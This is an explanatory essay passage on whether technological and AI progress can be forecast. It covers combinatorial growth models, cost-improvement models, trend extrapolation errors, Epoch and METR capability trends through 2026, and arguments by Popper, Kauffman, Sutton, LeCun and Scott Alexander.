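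The shape of the GDP curve isn't strong evidence either. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019), which supports the combinatorial theory, acknowledges that an ordinary growth model could produce the same curve if changes in the world economy had raised the rate of invention over one or two centuries. Koppl and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on that kind of special cause.

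Diamond's other main complaint is that the equation leaves out inventors and entrepreneurs. Since *P* is fixed, he argues, no person, law or institution can change the outcome. Koppl and colleagues reply that rulers who seize people's goods reduce *P*, but even a very low *P* eventually leads to a takeoff. Diamond answers that bad enough institutions could reduce *P* to zero. This is the same disagreement about arrival and timing as before. For most purposes, a takeoff delayed by 5,000 years would count as a different history.

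He is less convincing when he objects to measuring knowledge by the number of kinds of goods. He points out that Steve Jobs cut Apple's range of computers to four, but one company's product range is weak evidence about a whole economy. His other example is better, because the assembly line greatly increased output without adding a new kind of good for people to buy.

### Steady growth before an explosion

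The most worrying result for forecasters comes from a variant in which Cortês and colleagues separated improvements to single objects from combinations of objects. Each object produces 0.01 new ones per step by modification, while each possible combination has a one in a million chance of working. The number of objects starts at two, grows by almost exactly 1 per cent per step for about 200 steps, and then explodes.

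At 10 objects, reached after about 160 steps, combinations still add only about a hundredth as much as modifications. At 17 objects they add nearly as much, and soon afterwards they add vastly more. A trend fitted at step 160 would match the data very well, but Cortês and colleagues write that the steady phase gives "essentially no warning" of what follows. A long, steady trend can therefore precede a sudden change if a second process is growing unnoticed.

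Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues noticed that world population had been growing faster than exponentially, and calculated, partly as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. About ten years later population growth began to slow. The formula described the past well but didn't account for richer families having fewer children.

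### How connections between parts slow improvement

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, asked how quickly people can improve one technology whose parts affect each other. Engineers have known since the 1930s that the cost of many products falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. In the model, each attempt at improvement has three steps:

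1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for that component and for all the components it affects.
3. Keep the change only if their combined cost falls.

Suppose a component affects only itself and its cost *c* can be anything from 0 to 1, with every new value equally likely. A new draw is cheaper with probability *c*, and a cheaper draw saves *c*/2 on average, so the average saving per attempt is *c*²/2. This is 0.125 at a cost of 0.5 but only 0.005 at a cost of 0.1, because success is rarer and each success saves less. Starting from a cost of 1, the average cost after *t* attempts is exactly 1/(1 + *t*), so in the long run ten times as many attempts cut the average cost by 90 per cent.

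If *d* components change together, a random change has to lower their combined cost, and the chance of that falls in proportion to *cᵈ*. The long-run result becomes

*c* ∝ *t*^(−1/(γ*d*))

where γ measures how hard it is to find better components. The count *d* includes the component that was picked. With γ equal to 1, tenfold attempts have these effects:

| Components that change together (*d*) | Remaining cost | Reduction |
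|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 32% | 68% |
| 3 | 46% | 54% |
| 6 | 68% | 32% |

The number of components doesn't affect the exponent, so a technology with thousands of nearly independent parts can improve faster than one with ten closely connected parts. When some components have more connections than others, the component that improves most slowly eventually determines the overall pace.

Those slow components also determine whether progress is smooth. McNerney and colleagues simulated several designs 50,000 times each. When four components were equally slow, good and bad luck averaged out, so the runs stayed close together. When a single component was the bottleneck, its cost hardly moved for long stretches and then dropped sharply, at different times in different runs. Whether the pace of progress is repeatable can therefore depend on the design, even when the process of trial and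 error is the same.

The model tries to derive a rate of progress from a product's structure, but the rate is hard to check. A product whose cost falls by about 20 per cent with each doubling has γ*d* equal to 3. That could mean three connected components of ordinary difficulty or one isolated component that is very hard to improve. Nobody can count attempts, so researchers use total production or spending instead. Engineers also don't try changes at random, and they can redesign a product so that its parts interfere less with each other. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) adds that such search models can't explain why people who keep trying fall into two groups with diverging results.

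To get a trend over time, we also need to know how fast the number of attempts grows. If *d* is 3, γ is 1 and attempts increase by 30 per cent a year, cost falls by about 8 per cent a year. If funding stops growing and the number of attempts per year levels off, the same technology improves more and more slowly, so a trend that looks like a property of the technology may depend on investors.

### How far ahead trends can be trusted

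In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how well past cost trends predict later costs, without asking what causes the trends. They collected cost data for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and milk, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. At each point in the record, they estimated the trend from the preceding six years of data and extended it by up to 20 years. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

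They assumed that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. If the forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes, the expected squared error after *τ* years, in units of the squared size of a typical shock, is

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The term *τ* comes from future shocks, and *τ*²/*m* comes from the forecaster's uncertainty about the trend, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. When the trend is estimated from five yearly changes, the expected squared error is 2.4 after one year, 60 after ten and 200 after twenty, so the typical error is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one.

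Actual forecast errors grew with the horizon in much this way, but their squares were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts, because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. Allowing for this made the formula fit the data. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond gave a 5 per cent chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

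Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. Transistor costs fell by about 39 per cent a year, with yearly shocks of roughly 24 per cent, while for milk both figures were about 2 per cent. We should expect large forecasting errors for any technology that improves as fast as AI.

The test is somewhat too favourable to trends, because Farmer and Lafond used the whole record to decide which technologies were improving. One of the 13 they dropped was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, and a forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known to leave it out. Farmer and Lafond also had to use whatever data existed, which probably favours successful products. None of their series measured AI.

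Knowing how much people had produced didn't improve forecasts much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that forecasts based on total production usually err in the same direction as forecasts based on time, and by similar amounts. This may be because production often grows steadily over time, which makes it hard to tell whether time or effort drives improvement.

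### AI's capability trends up to late 2026

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose from 125.8 in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, to 142.3 in December 2024 with o1. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a score of 167 for that model.

Epoch estimates that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Its September 2026 analysis gives 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster trend has held for about two years. A forecaster who had extended the earlier trend of roughly 8 points a year from GPT-4 would have expected a best score of about 153 by September 2026, and would have predicted a score of 167 nearly two years too late. The faster trend began around the time reasoning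 models appeared, but Epoch dates the change to five months before OpenAI announced o1.

METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024, so forecasts depend heavily on the period chosen. Starting from 320 minutes, a year of growth would bring the horizon to about 19 hours at the slower rate and about 90 hours at the faster one.

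In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered some recent estimates by up to 20 per cent. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires the model to succeed 80 per cent of the time.

By then the measure was reaching its limit. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos, but warned in May that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer, and described its figures from June as not robust. The trend may have continued, accelerated or slowed since the spring of 2026, and we can't tell which from the time horizons. Epoch's index kept rising at about the same rate, which is some evidence against a sharp slowdown, though the index measures different things.

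Forecasters can use Farmer and Lafond's formula to estimate how uncertain it is to extend such trends. If Epoch's index behaved like the costs in their study, a forecast based on its ten quarterly changes since early 2024 would have a typical error about 3.3 times as large five years ahead as one year ahead. Uncertainty about the trend would account for two thirds of the expected squared error at five years. The formula doesn't allow for a hidden process like the one in Cortês and colleagues' model. AI's help with AI research, which METR measured at Anthropic, might be such a process.

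### Steady totals and unpredictable methods

Total progress can be predictable even when nobody can predict which projects will succeed. Suppose 1,000 research projects each have a 10 per cent chance of success in a given year, independently of the others, and each success adds equally to progress. There will usually be between 80 and 120 successes. With only 100 projects, the usual range is 4 to 16, which is much wider relative to the average.

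This explanation only partly fits AI, because the successes were very unequal. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gains they studied to one change, the move from LSTMs to transformers. If methods alone had driven progress, we would expect it to look more like McNerney's bottleneck, with long pauses and sudden drops.

But spending on compute grew too, and each company could buy more compute without waiting for a new idea. Under a scaling law, multiplying compute by the same factor every year reduces a model's removable error by the same percentage every year. Competition also helps smooth the trend, since Epoch tracks the best model from any company. When one laboratory's approach fails, another's may work, and the rest can copy it.

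The steady trend in Epoch's index is therefore some evidence that AI would have advanced at a similar pace in other histories with similar spending and competition. It is hardly any evidence that researchers would have used the same methods, because the index would look much the same if half of its recent gains had come from recurrent networks.

Nobody appears to have derived either AI trend from combinatorial structure. Epoch and METR fitted their trends to test results. *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the adjacent possible to abilities that emerge in language models, but does not calculate how many months a doubling should take. Theories that explain scaling laws by patterns in data come closer, but they predict error from the structure of the data, not from the number of ways to combine methods.

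McNerney and colleagues suggested a test that would suit machine learning. Researchers could chart which parts of a training system have to change when another part does, calculate *d* for several systems, and predict which should improve fastest per experiment. The parts do seem to interact, since the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested produced a much smaller gain together than their separate gains implied. Laboratories also keep records of their experiments, so they could count attempts far more accurately than historians of aircraft or solar panels can.

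## Can anyone forecast which machine learning methods come next?

A forecaster can extend the trend in Epoch's index without knowing which methods the next leading model will use. Some philosophers and scientists argue that nobody can know this in advance. Others have tried to predict it, and their less detailed predictions have been more accurate.

### Popper's argument

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

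1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results.
3. A society therefore cannot scientifically predict what it will come to know.
4. It therefore cannot predict its own history either.

Step 2 holds because a predictor that works out today what it will discover next year has already made the discovery. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with a conversation in the Stone Age. One man predicts that somebody will soon invent the wheel, and his friend asks what a wheel is. To answer, the first man has to describe the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so he invents the wheel.

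The man could still have predicted that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads. Weaver made that kind of prediction about translation in 1949. People can also describe a design before they know whether it works, and Popper's argument doesn't rule out putting odds on the result. A researcher in 2016 could have sketched a translation network based on attention alone and given it a 10 per cent chance of beating the LSTM.

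It also applies only to discovering methods, not to adopting them, and many methods exist for years before they catch on. DeepSeek published its method of scoring answers against each other 11 months before it released R1. Someone trying to predict the leading methods of 2025 could have found one of them in print in early 2024. Picking it out from thousands of other papers would have been very hard, but not logically impossible.

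Popper contrasts conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will follow") with unconditional prophecies. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, whereas societies are neither isolated nor repetitive. Scaling laws give conditional predictions. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The prediction worked because the smaller networks were trained by the same method as GPT-4, so it didn't help in guessing what might replace that method.

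Popper also warned that a trend is not a law, because it can reverse when the conditions behind it change. Trends can still support predictions if those predictions can be probabilities. Farmer and Lafond extended past cost trends and estimated quite well how large their forecast errors would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's interpretation of Popper's warning, that trends can't support predictions at all, is therefore too strong if probabilities count as predictions.

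### Kauffman's argument

Kauffman (2013) argues in *Beyond Reductionism Twice* that no procedure can list all the uses of a screwdriver, or be relied on to find a new one. People can turn screws with it, open a tin of paint, wedge a door, or tie it to a stick and spear fish. He reasons that the number of uses is indefinite and that the uses, unlike whole numbers, have no natural order. He also describes engineers designing a tractor, in a story he says may not be true. Their heavy engine kept breaking the chassis until one of them noticed that the engine block was rigid enough to serve as the chassis.

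Before a billiards game starts, a physicist can describe every possible arrangement of the balls, then use Newton's laws to work out which will occur. Kauffman argues that we can't list the economy's possibilities in this way, because each new use creates opportunities for others. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) make the same case for evolution in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*. In their terms, a new organism or habitat "enables" what follows but doesn't cause it.

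The history of graphics chips fits this argument well, since their makers were thinking of games and later of oil exploration. But the argument applies better to the uses of a method than to the method itself. A learning algorithm is a finite piece of code, and a computer could in principle list every possible program, starting with the shortest. AutoML-Zero searched a small part of such a list. Testing the full list would take far too long, but that limit is practical rather than logical. A forecaster also doesn't need a complete list of uses. A list of the ten most likely ones, with odds, would be useful even if it sometimes missed the one that mattered most.

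Longo and colleagues also mention the similar eyes of octopuses and vertebrates as a sign that evolution isn't simply random. They argue only against prediction, so someone could accept their whole argument and still expect the transformer to appear in most reruns of history.

Kauffman thinks some general features of such systems are still predictable. Suppose we draw many dots and join random pairs with lines. While there are fewer than half as many lines as dots, the dots form only small clusters. Soon after the number of lines passes that point, one giant cluster contains a large share of the dots. Nobody can predict which two dots will be joined next, but the giant cluster is almost certain to appear, whatever the dots represent.

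### Predicting which concepts researchers will combine

In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022, journal version 2023), Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues built a network of this kind from AI research. They extracted 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 papers and linked any two that appeared in the same title or abstract. The concepts joined up much as Kauffman's dots do. In 2001 the network had 19 separate clusters, the largest with 2,733 concepts, and by 2019 a single cluster contained 63,472.

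Krenn and colleagues then tested whether ten programs, several of them from a public competition, could predict individual links. Each program received the network as it had been one, three or five years before 2021, along with 10 million pairs of concepts that no paper had yet combined. It had to rank these pairs by how likely researchers were to combine them by 2021.

They scored each ranking by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen pair that became linked ranks above a randomly chosen pair that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best programs reached about 0.93 overall and above 0.995 for pairs that at least three papers went on to combine, which Krenn and colleagues call "quasi-deterministic".

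These scores are less impressive than they sound, because researchers combined only 1 to 3 per cent of the pairs. Suppose researchers combine 200 pairs out of 10,000. A ranking with an AUC of 0.93 could place 134 of those 200 above some cut-off, along with 490 of the other 9,800. Only about one in five of the predictions above the cut-off would be correct.

The best programs also relied heavily on popularity. They used hand-chosen features, such as how many links each concept already had and how many neighbours two concepts shared. A concept like "neural network" eventually gets linked to almost everything. The programs had some help from hindsight too, because the list of concepts came from papers published up to 2020. A concept that nobody had used by 2016 was on the list only because someone used it later.

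A correctly predicted link between two concepts doesn't specify how researchers will combine them or whether the combination will work. The transformer might not have shown up as a new link at all. Researchers had been combining attention with translation, and with recurrent networks, since 2014. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent part, and removing a component doesn't create a new link.

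A follow-up, *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024), comes closer to predicting value because it predicts which new pairs of concepts will lead to highly cited work. A neural network trained on data from 2016 scored an AUC of 0.948 when tested on data from 2019. But citations still measure researchers' interest, and researchers also cite methods that turn out not to work well.

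Connecting concepts can produce a more useful prediction when there is a reason to expect the connection to work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how Don Swanson linked two bodies of medical research in 1986 that no paper had connected. One reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and the other that blood is unusually viscous in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go numb in the cold. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help, and a small controlled trial published in 1989 found that it helped some patients.

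### Predicting which of two ideas will work better

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested predictions about results more directly in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They gave a language model descriptions of two research ideas with the same aim, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training, and asked it which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They took the ideas and results from conference papers, using about 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. All the test pairs came from papers published after the model's training data ended.

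The system combined a specially trained version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a program that looked up related papers. It chose correctly for 77 per cent of the test pairs. OpenAI's o3, a stronger reasoning model without the special training, did no better than guessing, even when it could look up papers. The system's skill therefore seems to have come from training on thousands of past results, not from general reasoning ability.

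Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts to judge pairs of ideas about language processing. The experts were right 48.9 per cent of the time, slightly below chance, while the system was right 64.4 per cent of the time on the same pairs. These percentages match 22 and 29 correct answers out of 45, so the gap could easily be partly luck. The experts' score is still a reason to be cautious about trusting a specialist's opinion on which method will work best.

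The task was also much easier than forecasting the next method, because someone had already thought of both ideas. Most published ideas worked well enough for their inventors to write a paper about them, so the test includes few outright failures. The system's accuracy was 63.6 per cent on unpublished ideas, some of them generated by AI.

Errors in comparing pairs add up when there are many candidates. Suppose a forecaster compares eight ideas in a knockout tournament, so the best idea has to win three comparisons. If each comparison is correct 77 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the best idea wins the tournament with probability 0.77³, or about 46 per cent. At 63.6 per cent accuracy, the probability falls to about 26 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for choosing at random. The forecaster would do somewhat better if the best idea were far ahead of the rest, since large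 differences should be easier to spot.

The benchmarks might also favour the wrong idea, because the design that does better in a small experiment may scale worse. A system trained on past papers would learn to predict the results of small experiments.

### Backtests on frozen literature

A backtest gives a forecasting method only the information available at some past date, then compares its output with what happened later. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) backtested a system on research about the atmospheres of planets around other stars. The system collected papers up to the end of 2020, extracted their main claims, and looked for claims that seemed to conflict. A human reviewer checked the 16 most promising conflicts and found only one real contradiction, in which two teams had measured winds on the same planet at about 8 and 1.7 kilometres per second.

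The system produced ten questions from such conflicts and from conclusions that relied on a single dataset. Mao then compared the questions with 1,891 papers from 2021 to 2026. Researchers had answered two, partly addressed seven, and raised the remaining one without settling it. One of the answered questions was whether a planet had as little water as a 2017 paper claimed, and later analyses found a normal amount.

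This is a promising way to find weak points in a body of research, but it is rather thin evidence of foresight. Later papers might have addressed ordinary questions about the same planets just as often, but the study made no such comparison. The literature stopped in 2020, but the language models that helped to word and rank the questions had probably been trained on later text. One question was whether observations by the James Webb telescope confirmed predictions made before its launch in December 2021.

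Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* by testing models on discoveries made after the models' training data ended. The models had to propose chemical formulas with given properties, or changes to DNA that would have a given effect. A proposal counted only if it exactly matched one of the later discoveries.

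Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared exactly once. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a statistical rule that explains why. If 20 of 100 observations are of things seen only once, the next observation has about a 20 per cent chance of being something not seen before. A model trained on such data learns to give new things a higher probability, so its outputs go further beyond its training data.

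It also makes more mistakes. If each plausible but untested statement has a probability γ of being true, a model that proposes such statements makes on average

γ / (1 − γ)

discoveries for every falsehood. When γ is one half, this is one discovery per falsehood, but when γ is 0.1 it is only one for every nine. A list of predicted methods would have the same problem, and someone would have to test each method to find the good ones. Chemical formulas are also easier to predict than methods, because the form of the answer is fixed in advance. Neither backtest covered machine learning.

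### Scoring Sutton and LeCun

Some researchers have made broader forecasts about which families of methods will succeed. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods able to use ever more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He named search and learning as two methods that seemed to improve without limit as computation grew. His evidence came from past work in fields including chess, Go and speech recognition, but he clearly meant his argument as advice about the future.

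The forecast has held up well. GPT-3 came out the next year, and much larger networks trained on much more text have since replaced many specialised language programs. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason by being rewarded, without examples of how to do it. There are exceptions, at least in the short run. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that transformed protein-structure prediction in 2020, included a good deal of specialised knowledge about proteins. In Krenn and colleagues' comparison, programs using features chosen by people beat those that learned their own.

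But the forecast left the choice of method mostly open. LSTMs and transformers are both general methods that learn, so Sutton's rule could not have given a researcher in 2016 a reason to prefer attention. The rule also doesn't settle whether to build language models. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that they follow his lesson, because they learn from text that people wrote rather than from their own experience.

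Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, said "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models), according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the AI news site Transformer. His alternative, JEPA ("joint embedding predictive architecture"), predicts a compressed description that leaves out unimportant detail, rather than every word or pixel. Meta's V-JEPA 2 used this approach to control a robot that moved objects it had never seen before.

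LeCun's main claim has no deadline, but he has also made some claims that can be tested.

| Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Sutton, 2019: general methods that use more computation will beat built-in human knowledge | Mostly right, but it fits many different methods |
| LeCun, January 2022: no language model will learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong within about a year |
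| LeCun, January 2025: within five years, nobody sensible will use language models as the main part of an AI system | Due by January 2030 |
| LeCun: scaling language models won't be enough for human-level AI | Unresolved |

In 2023 LeCun also gave a mathematical reason for doubting language models. If each word has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* words stays correct is

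P(correct) = (1 − *e*)*ⁿ*

If *e* is 1 per cent, a 100-word answer would be correct 37 per cent of the time, and a 1,000-word answer almost never. The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but R1-Zero learned to check and correct its own work. If we apply it to minutes of work instead of words, METR's time horizons imply that the error rate fell from about 18 per cent a minute for GPT-4 to 0.3 per cent for GPT-5. Either errors became much rarer or the models learned to correct them, and either way the argument no longer shows that long answers must fail.

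LeCun's main claim will be hard to judge because language models have changed since he first criticised them. Companies now train them by trial and error and connect them to other software. If such a system reached human level, he could say that it had needed more than scaling. The judgement also depends on how specifically we describe the methods. V-JEPA 2 is itself a transformer, so if JEPA succeeded, LeCun would have been right about the training method, but the network would still belong to the same family as today's language models.

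### The 2026 dispute over new paradigms

Other prominent researchers now share some of LeCun's doubts. Transformer quotes Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, as saying that 2020 to 2025 was an "age of scaling" and that AI has returned to an age of research. In 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would bet that researchers can find a new architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist, has long argued that scaling alone won't produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he treats Altman's statement as an admission.

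Altman said that a better architecture probably exists, which doesn't quite support the reading that AI can't reach human level without one. His bet is also a good example of what Popper's argument allows, because he predicted a discovery and its approximate size without being able to describe it.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, asks how soon such a discovery might come. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for *a* years will probably last about as long again. In a common version of the rule, the chance that it ends within the next *t* years is

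P(ends within *t* years) = *t* / (*a* + *t*)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25 per cent, and the chance within nine years is 50 per cent. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives about a 25 per cent chance of an advance on that scale within five years. He concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm shouldn't assume it is far away.

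The rule uses only the age of the old method, so it estimates when a new one will arrive but not what it will be. The estimate depends on what counts as a paradigm. Alexander also lists reasoning models, which date from 2024. If these count, the rule gives a 25 per cent chance that the next advance on that scale will arrive within eight months. The rule is also hard to refute. Alexander's list has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer networks of 1967 and deep learning. Applied in 1976, the rule would have given a 9/43, or 21 per cent, chance of waiting at least another 34 years, so even that delay wouldn't have been very surprising.

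Alexander adds that companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving. If progress stopped, they could quickly test the many proposals they already have on computers they have already built. One reader replying on Astral Codex Ten cites an argument by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes that no amount of extra training can turn a model that imitates text into one that keeps learning. If he is right, and AGI requires such learning, some of the proposals will be no use. Another reader says they left an AI doctorate in 2016 because deep learning looked like a fad.

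### Forecasting a capability instead of a route

Alexander's argument needs only one of the proposals to work, no matter which. The essay *Technology Forecasting* argues more generally that a technology fails only if every way of building it fails. Critics often show that one way will fail and wrongly conclude that nobody will build the technology. A critic of early aviation could have been right that no machine would soon fly by flapping its wings, but people would still have flown in balloons and aeroplanes.

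Suppose there are four independent routes to some capability, each with a 20 per cent chance of success by a given date. The chance that all four fail is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 59 per cent. A forecast that the capability will arrive by that date is therefore about three times as likely to be right as a forecast that a particular route will succeed.

The routes may share a bottleneck, a problem that people must solve before any of them can work. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone solves it, and each route still has a 20 per cent chance overall. Each must then have a 40 per cent chance once the problem is solved, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

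0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁴) ≈ 0.44

| Chance of clearing the shared bottleneck | Chance of each route once it is cleared | Chance that at least one route succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 20% | 59% |
| 50% | 40% | 44% |
| 25% | 80% | 25% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% |

In the last row, four routes are no better than one. A forecaster who counted the routes but missed the bottleneck would be three times too confident.

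A bottleneck also changes what we should conclude from failures. If the routes are independent, the fourth still has a 20 per cent chance after three have failed. If they all depend on a problem that has a 50 per cent chance of being solved, three failures suggest that nobody has solved it, and the fourth route's chance falls to about 7 per cent. Fusion power may be an example. Physicists have tried several ways of confining or compressing the fuel since the 1950s, and no fusion plant yet sells electricity. Every design has to produce more energy than it uses, and its materials have to survive the conditions inside.

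*Technology Forecasting* uses this reasoning to compare two ways of producing a human genome with chosen traits. One requires biologists to turn stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again over many generations, and there may be only one workable way to do that. The other is to build the genome chemically, which several competing techniques could do. The essay favors chemical synthesis, although the stem cell approach had a head start.

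Possible routes to human-level AI include larger language models, JEPA and similar models of the physical world, learning purely by trial and error, and combinations of neural networks with explicit logic. These routes aren't independent, since they all need advanced chips and most use deep learning. Sceptics also suspect a deeper bottleneck, because people learn from far less experience than machines do. A writer for the publication Transformer needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence, whereas Waymo's cars have covered more than 200 million miles. If every route needs a way to learn from so little experience, and nobody has found one, having many routes does little to improve the odds of success. But if machines can compensate for learning less from each experience with more data and practice, as language models have done in many subjects, this bottleneck doesn't exist.

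The calculation also assumes that we know all the routes. Adding one that nobody has thought of, with the same 20 per cent chance, would raise the figure for independent routes from 59 to 67 per cent. Popper's argument implies that we can't describe that route, but we can still include a probability for it in the estimate.

### Research by similar AI systems

If AI systems do more of the research, their choices might be easier to predict than people's, because copies of the same model tend to make similar choices. Chenglei Si and colleagues (2024) asked a language model for 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. Experts rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but only about 200 ideas per topic were distinct.

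People who use AI may also converge on similar topics. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) examined over 40 million natural science papers and found that scientists who used AI tools published more and were cited more, but as a group covered about 5 per cent less topic range. That may be partly because AI tools work best in fields that already have plenty of data. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* warns of "hypernormal science", in which AI gets better at prediction within existing theories while scientists ask fewer new kinds of question. The essay argues that a system trained on nineteenth-century electrical measurements might have predicted the next measurement perfectly without leading anyone to radio.

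AI research was already becoming more concentrated before researchers began using language models to help with it. In Krenn and colleagues' network, a shrinking share of the concepts accounted for a growing share of the links. They suggest that deep learning had crowded out other approaches, or that researchers had simply started to use more consistent terms.

A narrower search makes it easier to guess what researchers will try, but it can make the amount of progress harder to predict. Suppose that *n* projects each succeed with probability *p*, and that the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The typical deviation from the average number of successes is

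√[*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)]

In the earlier example of 100 independent projects, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the standard deviation from the expected 10 successes is 3. If the projects share a model's assumptions, and the correlation ρ between their outcomes is even 0.1 as a result, the standard deviation rises to about 10. A year with almost no successes or twice the expected number would then be quite likely.

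Companies could counteract this by using different models or asking for unusual ideas. AI systems can also try far more ideas than people can. If only 5 per cent of 4,000 proposals are distinct, that is still 200, more than most research groups could test in a year. Whether the search narrows overall depends on how much the extra volume makes up for the repetition, which nobody has measured for machine learning.

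If similar AI models did the research, forecasters with access to one of those models could also ask it what it would try next. Forecasters in 2016 had no copy of the team at Google to ask. But the model could only propose methods. Forecasters would have to run the experiments to find out which ones worked, and by then they would have made the discovery themselves, as in MacIntyre's story.
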